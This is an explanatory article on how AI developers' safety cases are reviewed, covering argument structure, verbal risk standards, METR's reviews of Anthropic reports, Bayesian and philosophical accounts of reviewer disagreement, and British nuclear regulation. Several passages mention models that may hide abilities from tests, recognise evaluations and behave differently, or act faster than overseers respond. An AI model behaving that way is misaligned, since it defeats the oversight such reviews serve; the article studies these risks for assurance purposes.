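# How regulators and independent reviewers evaluate AI developers' safety cases and handle lasting disagreement

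## What a safety case is and who reviews it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore installations and railways write safety cases to satisfy a regulator. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also taken an interest in the method. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone else reviews it, and then an executive, a board or a public authority decides.

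The standard an AI safety case has to meet is usually stated in words, without a numerical threshold. A developer may argue that a risk is "very low" and a reviewer may read the same evidence and not be convinced, with no number to settle the disagreement.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to British nuclear power in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, firms traditionally showed that their plants were safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases developed as the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Safety cases for frontier AI* and propose using safety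 cases for AI. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics argue that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the exercise can produce false assurance.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety frameworks, which are their policies for severe risks, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) set out a research agenda on them in 2024. Anthropic calls its published argument about the level of risk from its models a "risk report". It is an unusual safety case because it comes out every three to six months and covers many models at once, while a conventional safety case covers one system.

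Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, doubt that AI developers have borrowed enough from that field. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are one step among many. They argue that AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished, and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none.

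### The parts of a case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The top-level claim is the conclusion the whole case is meant to support. Narrower claims sit beneath it, and the evidence, such as test results, records and expert opinion, is at the bottom. The argument is the reasoning that links each level to the one above, so that the upper claim should hold if the lower ones do. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that links them.

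Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a case of this kind for cyberattacks. Cut down to a few lines, it might run like this:

- Top-level claim: the model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. "Serious help" means lifting a person without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
- Supporting claim A: the model is bad at the tasks that an attack requires. The evidence is its score on a set of "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver hunts for a string of characters hidden in a target system. It scored below the level of an apprentice.
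- Supporting claim B: the scores reflect what the model can really do. The evidence is a log of how hard the testers tried. They gave the model extra tools, reworked the prompts and trained it further on solved examples, and stopped when more effort gained them little.
- Defeater: somebody outside the company may know a better way of getting work out of the model, and may have kept quiet about it.

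Most of the difficulty is in the steps between these lines. Claim A replaces a question nobody can test directly (could this model help an attacker?) with a testable one (does it solve these puzzles?). This substitution works only if the puzzles resemble real attacks and the pass mark corresponds to an apprentice's ability, so a reviewer can accept every score and still reject the case. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set the pass mark through trials with people, but they point out that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. They also note that testers under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks the model fails.

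This is also why safety engineers insist that an argument connect evidence to the claim it supports. Feakins and colleagues point out that the cyber template omits this argument for its claim about novel kinds of attack.

A developer can respond to the defeater in the example by gathering more evidence, for instance by following public leaderboards to see what techniques other people use. It can also lower the pass mark, so that even a model that outsiders have improved would stay short of dangerous ability. Or someone with authority can decide to accept the defeater without removing it, which makes it a residual doubt.

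Accepted and unresolved doubts are normal in a serious safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters that its authors found while trying to make the argument logically valid, revisiting the defeaters of an earlier component case, brainstorming as a group, and drafting. One is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is poor at hiding. The authors rate this defeater "High" and mark it acknowledged but unresolved. They add that an open defeater is not evidence that the case will fail. That seems right, but reviewers must still decide how many open defeaters a case can have and how serious they can be.

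### Standards in words

A qualitative criterion is a standard of acceptance stated in words rather than numbers, such as "no unacceptable risk", "very low" or "unlikely". A criterion is still qualitative when the evidence includes numbers, such as test scores, if nobody has said which numbers would be enough.

Other industries often set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues give a sample threshold under which a system poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. An AI developer has no way at present to show that a model falls below it. If testers run a model ten thousand times and nothing goes wrong, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above roughly three in ten thousand runs. That rate is thousands of times higher than one in ten million. It is also a rate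 per test run, under test conditions, and converting it into a yearly chance of disaster in the world would require many guesses about who uses the model and for what.

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative criterion because, they write, tying test results to a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour "that is currently not within reach". They wanted to avoid false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. False precision could easily arise in an approach they suggest for later research, in which developers give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities up the tree. In the example above, a team might put 90% on claim A and, if A is true, 85% on claim B, which gives a 76.5% probability that both claims hold. The multiplication is correct, but the last digit is meaningless because both inputs were impressions.

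Goemans and colleagues admit that expressing confidence in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, one of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having harmful aims across the board without anyone having noticed) is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four narrower claims, two that the danger is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". This isn't necessarily a mistake, because separate lines of evidence can together justify more confidence than any of them gives alone. But how much more depends on how independent they are, and a reader has to judge that without any arithmetic to check.

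Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) defines a capability threshold (a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will do more to show or ensure safety) for models that automate AI research. The threshold is partly numerical, since one way to cross it is for the models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For any developer past the threshold, Anthropic recommends a qualitative standard, "a strong argument" that the developer's safeguards suffice, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or protections that will take. It also concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not.

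Buhl and colleagues expect criteria to become more numerical as methods improve. Even a good estimate of risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what the benefits are worth. Goemans and colleagues leave that judgement out of their template and assume that someone else has already made it.

### Who does the reviewing

A developer's internal reviewers can see nearly everything, but they work for the people whose plans they might upset. At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk report and colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies'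 models pose the risk anyway.

An independent reviewer is an outsider who judges the developer's safety case but has no legal power over the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that such review is meant to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers whether a report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and what would reduce the risk further. It bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several of these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. A reviewer working this way can find holes in the argument, but the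 developer has already chosen which dangers to discuss and which evidence to present.

An outside evaluator can instead make its own assessment, starting from the question rather than the developer's answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The same organisation can also do both kinds of work. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a critique of what Anthropic had written on the subject.

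An assessment from scratch needs far more access than a critique does. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", so that outsiders could come closer to understanding its systems as well as it does. The law professor Lilian Edwards, however, calls evaluators embedded alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", as quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026). Krywko also reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves.

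A regulator is a public body with legal power over the developer or operator. Buhl and colleagues write that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a firm cannot get its licence to build or operate until the regulator has approved the safety case. Internal reviewers, independent reviewers and evaluators can embarrass a developer and may well change its mind, but under a voluntary policy like Anthropic's, the company makes the final decision. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and determined which safety arguments are adequate.

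### Two verdicts

A reviewer may find that a safety case's conclusion is true, or that the case establishes it, and readers often confuse these two verdicts. The reviewer may use anything they know to reach the first, but only what the developer has put into the case to reach the second.

A reviewer can agree with a safety case's conclusion but find its evidence inadequate, as METR (2026) did in a review published in May. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by information from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field of research.

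The truth of the safety case's conclusion is what matters when deciding whether to withdraw Opus 4.6, but the quality of the case probably matters more when deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next one. The evidence that reassured METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and similar evidence about the next model will not exist on the day of its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accordingly assesses whether each major claim is supported by adequate information and rigorous analysis, and whether the reviewers agree with it.

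A regulator with the power to refuse has to care most about whether the developer's argument is convincing. The usual convention, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, is to assume that a system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. A regulator who applies this rule will sometimes turn down a safe system without making a mistake. The opposite error is harder to catch, because a case can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong if none of them thought of the objection that defeats it.

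## Why well-informed reviewers can keep disagreeing

Two careful reviewers can read the same safety case, discuss it at length and still disagree about whether the system is safe enough. Their disagreement can have several sources, and new evidence can remove only some of them.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Can more evidence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous claim | One reader takes "very low risk" to mean one in a thousand, another one in a million | No, the parties have to agree on a meaning |
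| Unequal evidence | The developer has read internal incident logs and the reviewer has not | Yes, if the developer can share the logs |
| Different starting beliefs | One reviewer expected the model to be weak before seeing any tests | Yes, but it may take more than anyone has |
| Different views of what the evidence shows | One reviewer thinks a test would have exposed a dangerous ability, another thinks it could have missed it | Only evidence about how good the test is |
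| Different tolerance of risk | Two reviewers put the chance of harm at 2%, and only one of them would release the model | No |
| Incentives | A delay would cost the developer money | No, and incentives also affect which evidence the developer gathers |

An ambiguous claim is probably the simplest of these to fix, but reviewers can easily mistake it for a deeper dispute. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (safety cases are a type of assurance case), discusses an example from aircraft software. One claim is that the software requirements are "traceable to" the requirements for the whole system. If "traceable" covers only the conditions that the software requirements spell out, the claim could be true even if a default instruction for all other situations adds behaviour that nobody asked for. Rushby finds such gaps by imagining a situation in which the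 conclusion is false, then checking whether the supporting claims rule it out. Two reviewers who disagree about "very low risk" could likewise each describe a situation that would make the phrase false.

Differences in risk tolerance are easy to hide. If a reviewer says only that a model is "not safe enough", the developer can't tell whether the reviewer doubts the evidence or wants a stricter standard. It helps to ask reviewers how likely they think the harm is and, separately, how likely it would have to be for them to object.

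### Two reviewers and one test result

Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and the model fails every task. Before the test, one reviewer, an optimist, put the chance that the model lacked the ability at 90%, and another, a sceptic, put it at 50%.

How much the result should change each reviewer's confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both reviewers agree that a model without the ability would certainly fail all the tasks, but they disagree about how often a model with the ability would fail all of them. The optimist thinks this would happen only one time in ten, because the testers worked hard to bring out the model's abilities, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The sceptic thinks it would happen half the time, which gives a ratio of 2.

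Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given evidence. To apply it, each reviewer converts their starting probability into odds and multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

| Reviewer | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 9 to 1 | 10 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% |
| Sceptic | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| Sceptic, if persuaded that the ratio is 10 | 1 to 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
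| Optimist, if persuaded that the ratio is 2 | 9 to 1 | 2 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |

Both reviewers become more confident, but the optimist ends at about 99% and the sceptic at about 67%. If the developer must reach 95%, the optimist would pass the case and the sceptic would not. Even if the sceptic fully accepted the optimist's view of the test's quality, the sceptic would reach only 91%. The remaining gap comes from their different levels of initial confidence. With a ratio of 2, the optimist would also fall just below 95% and would not pass the case.

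More evidence can overcome a difference in starting beliefs if the reviewers agree on how to read it. A second independent test with a ratio of 10 would raise the sceptic's odds to 100 to 1, or 99%. But if the sceptic gives each test a ratio of only 2, it takes five independent tests to pass 95%. Tests that share a weakness are not independent, so the fifth may add almost nothing.

A reviewing body could also ask all reviewers to start from the same probability. Rushby observes that people assessing assurance cases typically profess ignorance at the start, and that a probability of 50% is one way to represent this. If the optimist also started at 50%, the two would finish at 91% and 67%, and the whole gap would come from how they judge the test. The developer would then know what to work on, even if neither reviewer changed their mind. These figures are invented. Real reviewers mostly weigh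 evidence in words, and it would take experiments to find out whether asking them for numbers helps.

### What a clean test record can show

The obvious reply to a sceptic is to run more tests. When the claim is about how often a system fails, statisticians can use the number of runs without a failure to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about 5%, so 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

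If every run is clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who might wrongly conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. That may still not be enough for a widely used model, since one that handles a million requests a day and fails once in 10,000 would fail a hundred times a day.

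The probability that the true rate is below the limit depends partly on what the reviewer believed beforehand, so the 95% here is not that probability. After 300 runs without a failure, a reviewer who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect a rate of about 1 in 300. A reviewer who began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, should expect about 1 in 600. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the starting belief on all available information, partly because different "noninformative" choices can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit may backfire when used in a later calculation.

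The rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of a statistics textbook explains. AI evaluations seldom meet either condition. Testers often write a few prompts and produce many near-copies of each, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too. If 300 prompts are really 30 groups of ten near-copies, they provide closer to 30 trials' worth of evidence, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%. Developers also fix the failures they find and test again, so a final round without failures partly reflects how well they have fitted the model to those tests.

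Making the tests representative is just as hard. *Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction to the method for AI, describes current evaluations as covering "some narrow threats under some circumstances". Users may give a model tools it did not have in testing or set it much longer tasks. An attacker searches for a prompt that works, whereas the formula in effect assumes that prompts are picked at random. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

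Running more tests of the same kind cannot fix an unrepresentative test. Suppose the sceptic thinks that, if the model has the dangerous ability, there is a 50% chance that this kind of test could never reveal it. Then a model with the ability would produce a clean record at least half the time, however many times the test was run, and the likelihood ratio could never exceed 2. Thirty thousand runs would leave the sceptic at 67%, the same as before. Checking the test itself might help, for example by giving the testers models known to have the ability and counting how many they catch.

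### Aumann's agreement theorem

A result in economics seems to imply that the optimist and the sceptic should not be able to keep disagreeing. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with, before getting any particular information. Common knowledge means each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence and have not told each other what it was.

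The proof starts from the narrowest fact about the world that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person might have any of several bodies of information consistent with this fact. If it is common knowledge that she puts 70% on the claim, she would put 70% on it whichever of these she had. The average over all of them is therefore 70%, so anyone with her prior who knew only the common fact would also put 70% on the claim. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since their shared prior assigns the claim a single probability given the common fact, his probability must also be 70%.

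People can reach agreement by exchanging only probabilities because, as the economists Cowen and Hanson write in a passage quoted by Econlib, another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they compare numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

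Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Someone who saw three heads and a tail would also say 2/3, so neither can tell from the other's number how much evidence is behind it. Each may then give more weight to their own tosses. Aumann's result implies that they will end up agreeing if they keep revising and announcing new numbers, but one exchange may not be enough.

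Several of the theorem's assumptions fail when outsiders review an AI safety case:

- **The same prior.** Reviewers come with different expectations about how AI systems behave, and there is no long record of similar systems to correct them. The assumption is also more demanding than it looks, because a prior in Aumann's sense covers everything, including how often a test misses an ability. If reviewers disagree about that even without any difference in information, they have different priors, even if both put 50% on the claim itself.
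- **Common knowledge.** A developer that calls a risk "very unlikely" has not told anyone its probability. Even a number becomes common knowledge only if the parties trust each other, and a reviewer may suspect that a developer with a product to sell is less confident than it sounds.
- **Correct reasoning.** Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic bias. He added a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant.

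The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily", though he did not find this conclusive. He also remarked that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately. This suggests that if a developer and a reviewer have shared everything they can and still disagree widely, exchanging verdicts again is unlikely to help, and they should look for the assumption on which they differ.

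### Whether to move towards an equally informed opponent

A reviewer cannot use Aumann's theorem to decide what to do when its assumptions fail. Philosophers have argued about the related question of how someone should respond when an "epistemic peer", a person with the same evidence and equally good judgement, comes to a different conclusion.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that when two equally reliable people disagree, both should usually move towards the other's view. In his best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Neither has drunk more wine than the other or feels unusually sure of the sum. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely to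 be right. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same "equal weight view".

A harder example from Christensen is closer to a safety review. Two doctors examine a patient, read the same records and discuss the case as thoroughly as anyone could. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data a little better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler theory a 65% probability, while the second cares more about fit and gives the other theory 65%. The treatment for the simpler theory is excruciatingly painful. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't say that his colleague's view is as well supported as his own and still order the painful treatment. He must either think that she has weighed the evidence badly or become less confident.

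According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equal weight view also requires that any reason for discounting a peer's opinion be independent of the disagreement itself. Under this view, a developer may discount a reviewer who has not seen the relevant logs, but may not conclude that a reviewer is incompetent merely because the reviewer denies that the model is safe.

On the other side, Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people should believe what their total evidence supports, and that the opinions of others are only part of that evidence. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence supports a probability of 30% for a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They then meet and split the difference at 80%. It seems strange that 80% should be the reasonable view when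 both of them misjudged the evidence.

Defenders of equal weight answer that a logician who makes a subtle error in a proof may reasonably believe the proof works after a capable colleague also misses the error, because misleading evidence is still evidence. Another objection is that the same evidence may permit more than one reasonable conclusion, so a peer's disagreement need not show that anyone has made a mistake. A philosopher interviewed by 3:16 AM replies that the best reason for moving toward a peer's view was always doubt about one's reliability rather than one's rationality, since even a perfectly rational forecaster can be wrong about the rain.

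The case for moving toward the other person's view seems strongest where there is a record of who tends to be right, as with the restaurant bills. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, but that doesn't justify ignoring other reviewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who have no reason to think either party is better placed to judge should probably respond much as peers would.

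Kelly's example is most useful to the people who have to act on the reviews. If a board hears that one reviewer is at 99% and another at 67%, it could average them and get 83%. The average would hide that the reviewers disagree about how often a test misses a dangerous ability, which someone could investigate. The board also couldn't tell from the average whether both reviewers had misread the evidence.

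A board that lacks expertise may have to decide which reviewer to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman thought a novice could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Experts on AI risk have little track record to judge, so their interests and arguments have to count for more.

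### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases make it harder to judge evidence fairly. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence in its favour. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe", she writes in the slides for *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. People whose goal is to show that a system is safe will focus on the evidence that it is.

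Leveson thinks review does not correct for bias in safety cases, because reviewers have the same bias as authors. In a 2014 post to an engineers' mailing list, she added that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might make. She recalled a European regulator who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for him to understand. When she asked how he could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. If she is right, agreement between a developer and its reviewer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewer may have just followed the developer's reasoning.

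Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe what companies must do, based on past accidents. She argued on the same list that a required process is not open to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. She also favours analysts who set out to find dangers. Her slides describe a study of a new US missile defence system by people who were not its advocates. They found so many ways for a missile to launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. The study shows how much a deliberate search for danger can find, though the slides do not compare its findings with what a safety case for the same system would have found.

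Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is real. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk credible, and Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of it. But the defenders argue that other approaches share the bias and that reviewers can do something about it. Peter Ladkin asked on the mailing list why assessors in civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, would not suffer from it just as badly. Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated offshore oil and gas in Britain under safety case rules, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rigorous challenge by a regulator is meant to counter the bias, and that Leveson had paid too little attention to that challenge. He also pointed out that prescriptive rules contain their own safety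 argument, which is that anyone who follows the rules will be safe.

Rushby agrees that authors are likely to justify their case when they should be challenging it, but notes that motivated outsiders are known to be effective critics of other people's arguments. He recommends a systematic search for defeaters, with a record of each one and how the authors dealt with it. But nobody can tell when such a search is complete, and a long list of easy objections can make it look thorough.

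Neither side has good data. Leveson cited civil aviation's excellent safety record, but in the same exchange she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation. Wilkinson disputed her claim that offshore oil had a much higher accident rate under safety cases, but conceded that few rigorous studies existed.

Leveson's criticism of safety cases probably fits AI better than her remedy does. Prescriptive rules work best when there is a long history of accidents to learn from, and the dangers that most worry AI developers have no such history. But her complaint that authors select their own evidence fully applies to a company that designs the tests, runs them and writes the case. Habli and colleagues reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but it is closer to the truth for AI, as Feakins and colleagues complain.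 A regulator could borrow part of Leveson's remedy by requiring some tests that the developer does not choose, and let the developer argue the rest of the case. Wilkinson notes that Britain and Australia already combine prescriptive rules with safety cases offshore.

Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed in the mailing list exchange that the two camps settle at least the smaller questions by experiment. He wanted to know whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders reviewers in finding weaknesses, and how much worse they do if someone has first led them to believe the system is probably safe. He suggested that opponents design the experiments together, so that both sides would have reason to accept the results.

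## How nuclear and offshore regulators review a safety case

Wilkinson replied to Leveson that regulators can counter the bias in a safety case by challenging it rigorously. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its guidance for inspectors, so outsiders can see what it thinks a rigorous challenge involves. The guidance shows only how inspectors are supposed to review a safety case, and those short of time may do less.

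Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain without a licence from ONR. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), each licence carries 36 conditions, and breaking one is an offence punishable by an unlimited fine or prison. One condition requires an "adequate" safety case.

ONR is rewriting much of this guidance. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the Prime Minister had commissioned, called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation. ONR (2026) reported in March that the government had accepted all the recommendations. ONR has since drafted new Safety Assessment Principles, the main standards that inspectors apply to safety cases. In *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR said it expected the final version in December 2026.

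### The operator's own review

If an operator wants to modify the cooling system of a working reactor, its own people have to review the safety case before ONR makes its final assessment. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide to the licence condition on safety documents, describes how this review should work. Peer reviewers check that the authors have identified the hazards properly, made acceptable assumptions and used recognised methods to work out the consequences of an accident. If the change is significant enough, people independent of both the authors and the plant's operations make a separate safety assessment. The case then goes to the company's Nuclear Safety Committee for advice.

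The amount of review depends on how much harm the work could do if it were planned or carried out badly, not on the operator's estimate of the risk. This seems wise, because an operator who mistakenly estimated a low risk could otherwise avoid the review meant to catch that mistake.

ONR also inspects the review process. Its inspectors talk to authors, reviewers and committee members, and look at what the company did with reviewers' findings. They ask whether staff have time to read the documents, and whether staff see the steps in the process as defences or as obstacles. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) adds that an operator that uses AI to write parts of a safety case should oversee the result and tell readers where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis.

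### What the operator has to prove

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually talk about making risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and ONR treats the two phrases as equivalent.

The courts explained what this means in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The employer weighs the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to reduce it, in money, time or trouble. It may stop adding safety measures only when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* summarises this as two questions for the operator: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that?

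The operator has to answer both questions. If it cannot show that a further measure would be grossly disproportionate, it has to take the measure. ONR does not have to prove that the plant is dangerous. In *The purpose, scope, and content of safety cases* (2022), the guide it used until June 2026, ONR expected operators to search systematically for hazards and for ways that equipment could fail. Operators also had to identify and justify each departure from good engineering practice.

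Most of these arguments are qualitative, but an operator may add a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the accident that worries the reviewers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would do £1 billion of harm, including deaths and cleanup costs. An extra pump would halve the chance, and the plant has 20 years left to run. The pump would then prevent £50,000 of harm a year on average, or £1 million in total. If it costs £5 million, the cost is five times the benefit.

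Whether five times is "grossly" disproportionate is a matter of judgement. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. The operator could leave out the pump under a factor of two but would have to buy it under a factor of ten. The courts have never fixed a number. ONR takes ten as its starting point for high risks and then decides case by case.

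ONR restricts what can go into the calculation. The operator may count profit lost while the plant is shut for the work, but may not argue that it cannot afford a measure. It also may not count costs that fall on other companies. ONR will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument or as a justification for poor engineering.

A test of this kind can sometimes let reviewers agree on a decision even when they disagree about probability. With a factor of ten, the operator has to buy the pump as long as the yearly chance of the accident is above 1 in 20,000. One reviewer might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 15,000, and they would still agree about the pump. Reviewers of an AI safety case could ask whether a developer should add a particular safeguard, and might agree on the answer even if they disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. They would still have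 to think of the safeguard first. The test also only compares a plant with a slightly safer version, so passing it does not mean that the remaining risk is small.

Some people dispute that the sacrifice has to be *grossly* disproportionate. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce wanted the government to give ONR statutory directions on how to interpret ALARP. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that, according to the Centre for British Progress, some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

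### Where numbers come in

ONR sets numerical targets for nine measures of risk, marking the boundaries between "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" risks. In the ONR draft, a person's chance of dying in a radiation accident becomes unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the boundaries are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

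Meeting all nine targets does not by itself fulfil an operator's legal duty, which applies however small the risk is. If a plant's risk is in the tolerable region and the operator could cheaply halve it, the operator must do so. Apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, the targets are ONR's own policy and have no legal force.

ONR may also let a plant keep running after it misses a target. A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable. For example, some stores of nuclear waste are dangerous, but switching them off would not make them safer. ONR allows an operator to continue above the upper boundary only if no practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term, and it expects a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is practicable.

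Inspectors use the numbers mainly to decide where to spend their time. They give urgent attention to a plant above the upper boundary. For a plant below the lower one, they check that the estimate of risk is credible and do not press for further improvements. ONR has called the lower boundary the "basic safety objective", but the draft renames it the "regulatory focus level" and warns against treating it as a target. The old name probably made it too easy to think that an operator who reached the number had done enough.

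These targets are only useful if someone can estimate the risk. Because the worst nuclear accidents are rare, there is little experience to go on, so ONR expects an operator to support its case with several independent lines of argument. It also expects cautious assumptions, though it recognises that these can hide useful safety measures. If an analyst assumes that a severe accident would overwhelm every defence, it may look as if no further measure would help, even when a realistic analysis would have found one that did.

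ONR does not use this framework for security. Saboteurs plan and adapt, and ONR considers such threats unsuited to numerical estimates of risk. Its inspectors instead consider the current threats, how attractive and vulnerable a target is, and how much harm an attack could do. AI developers face the same difficulty with people who misuse their models. ONR has decades of experience and still does not estimate the risk of deliberate attacks numerically, so it is hard to fault AI developers for describing the risk of misuse in words.

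### How inspectors test a case

An inspector can seldom read everything in a submission. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells ONR's inspectors to look broadly at the main claims and arguments, then spend most of their effort on the parts that are most significant, new or uncertain, with a few samples from elsewhere.

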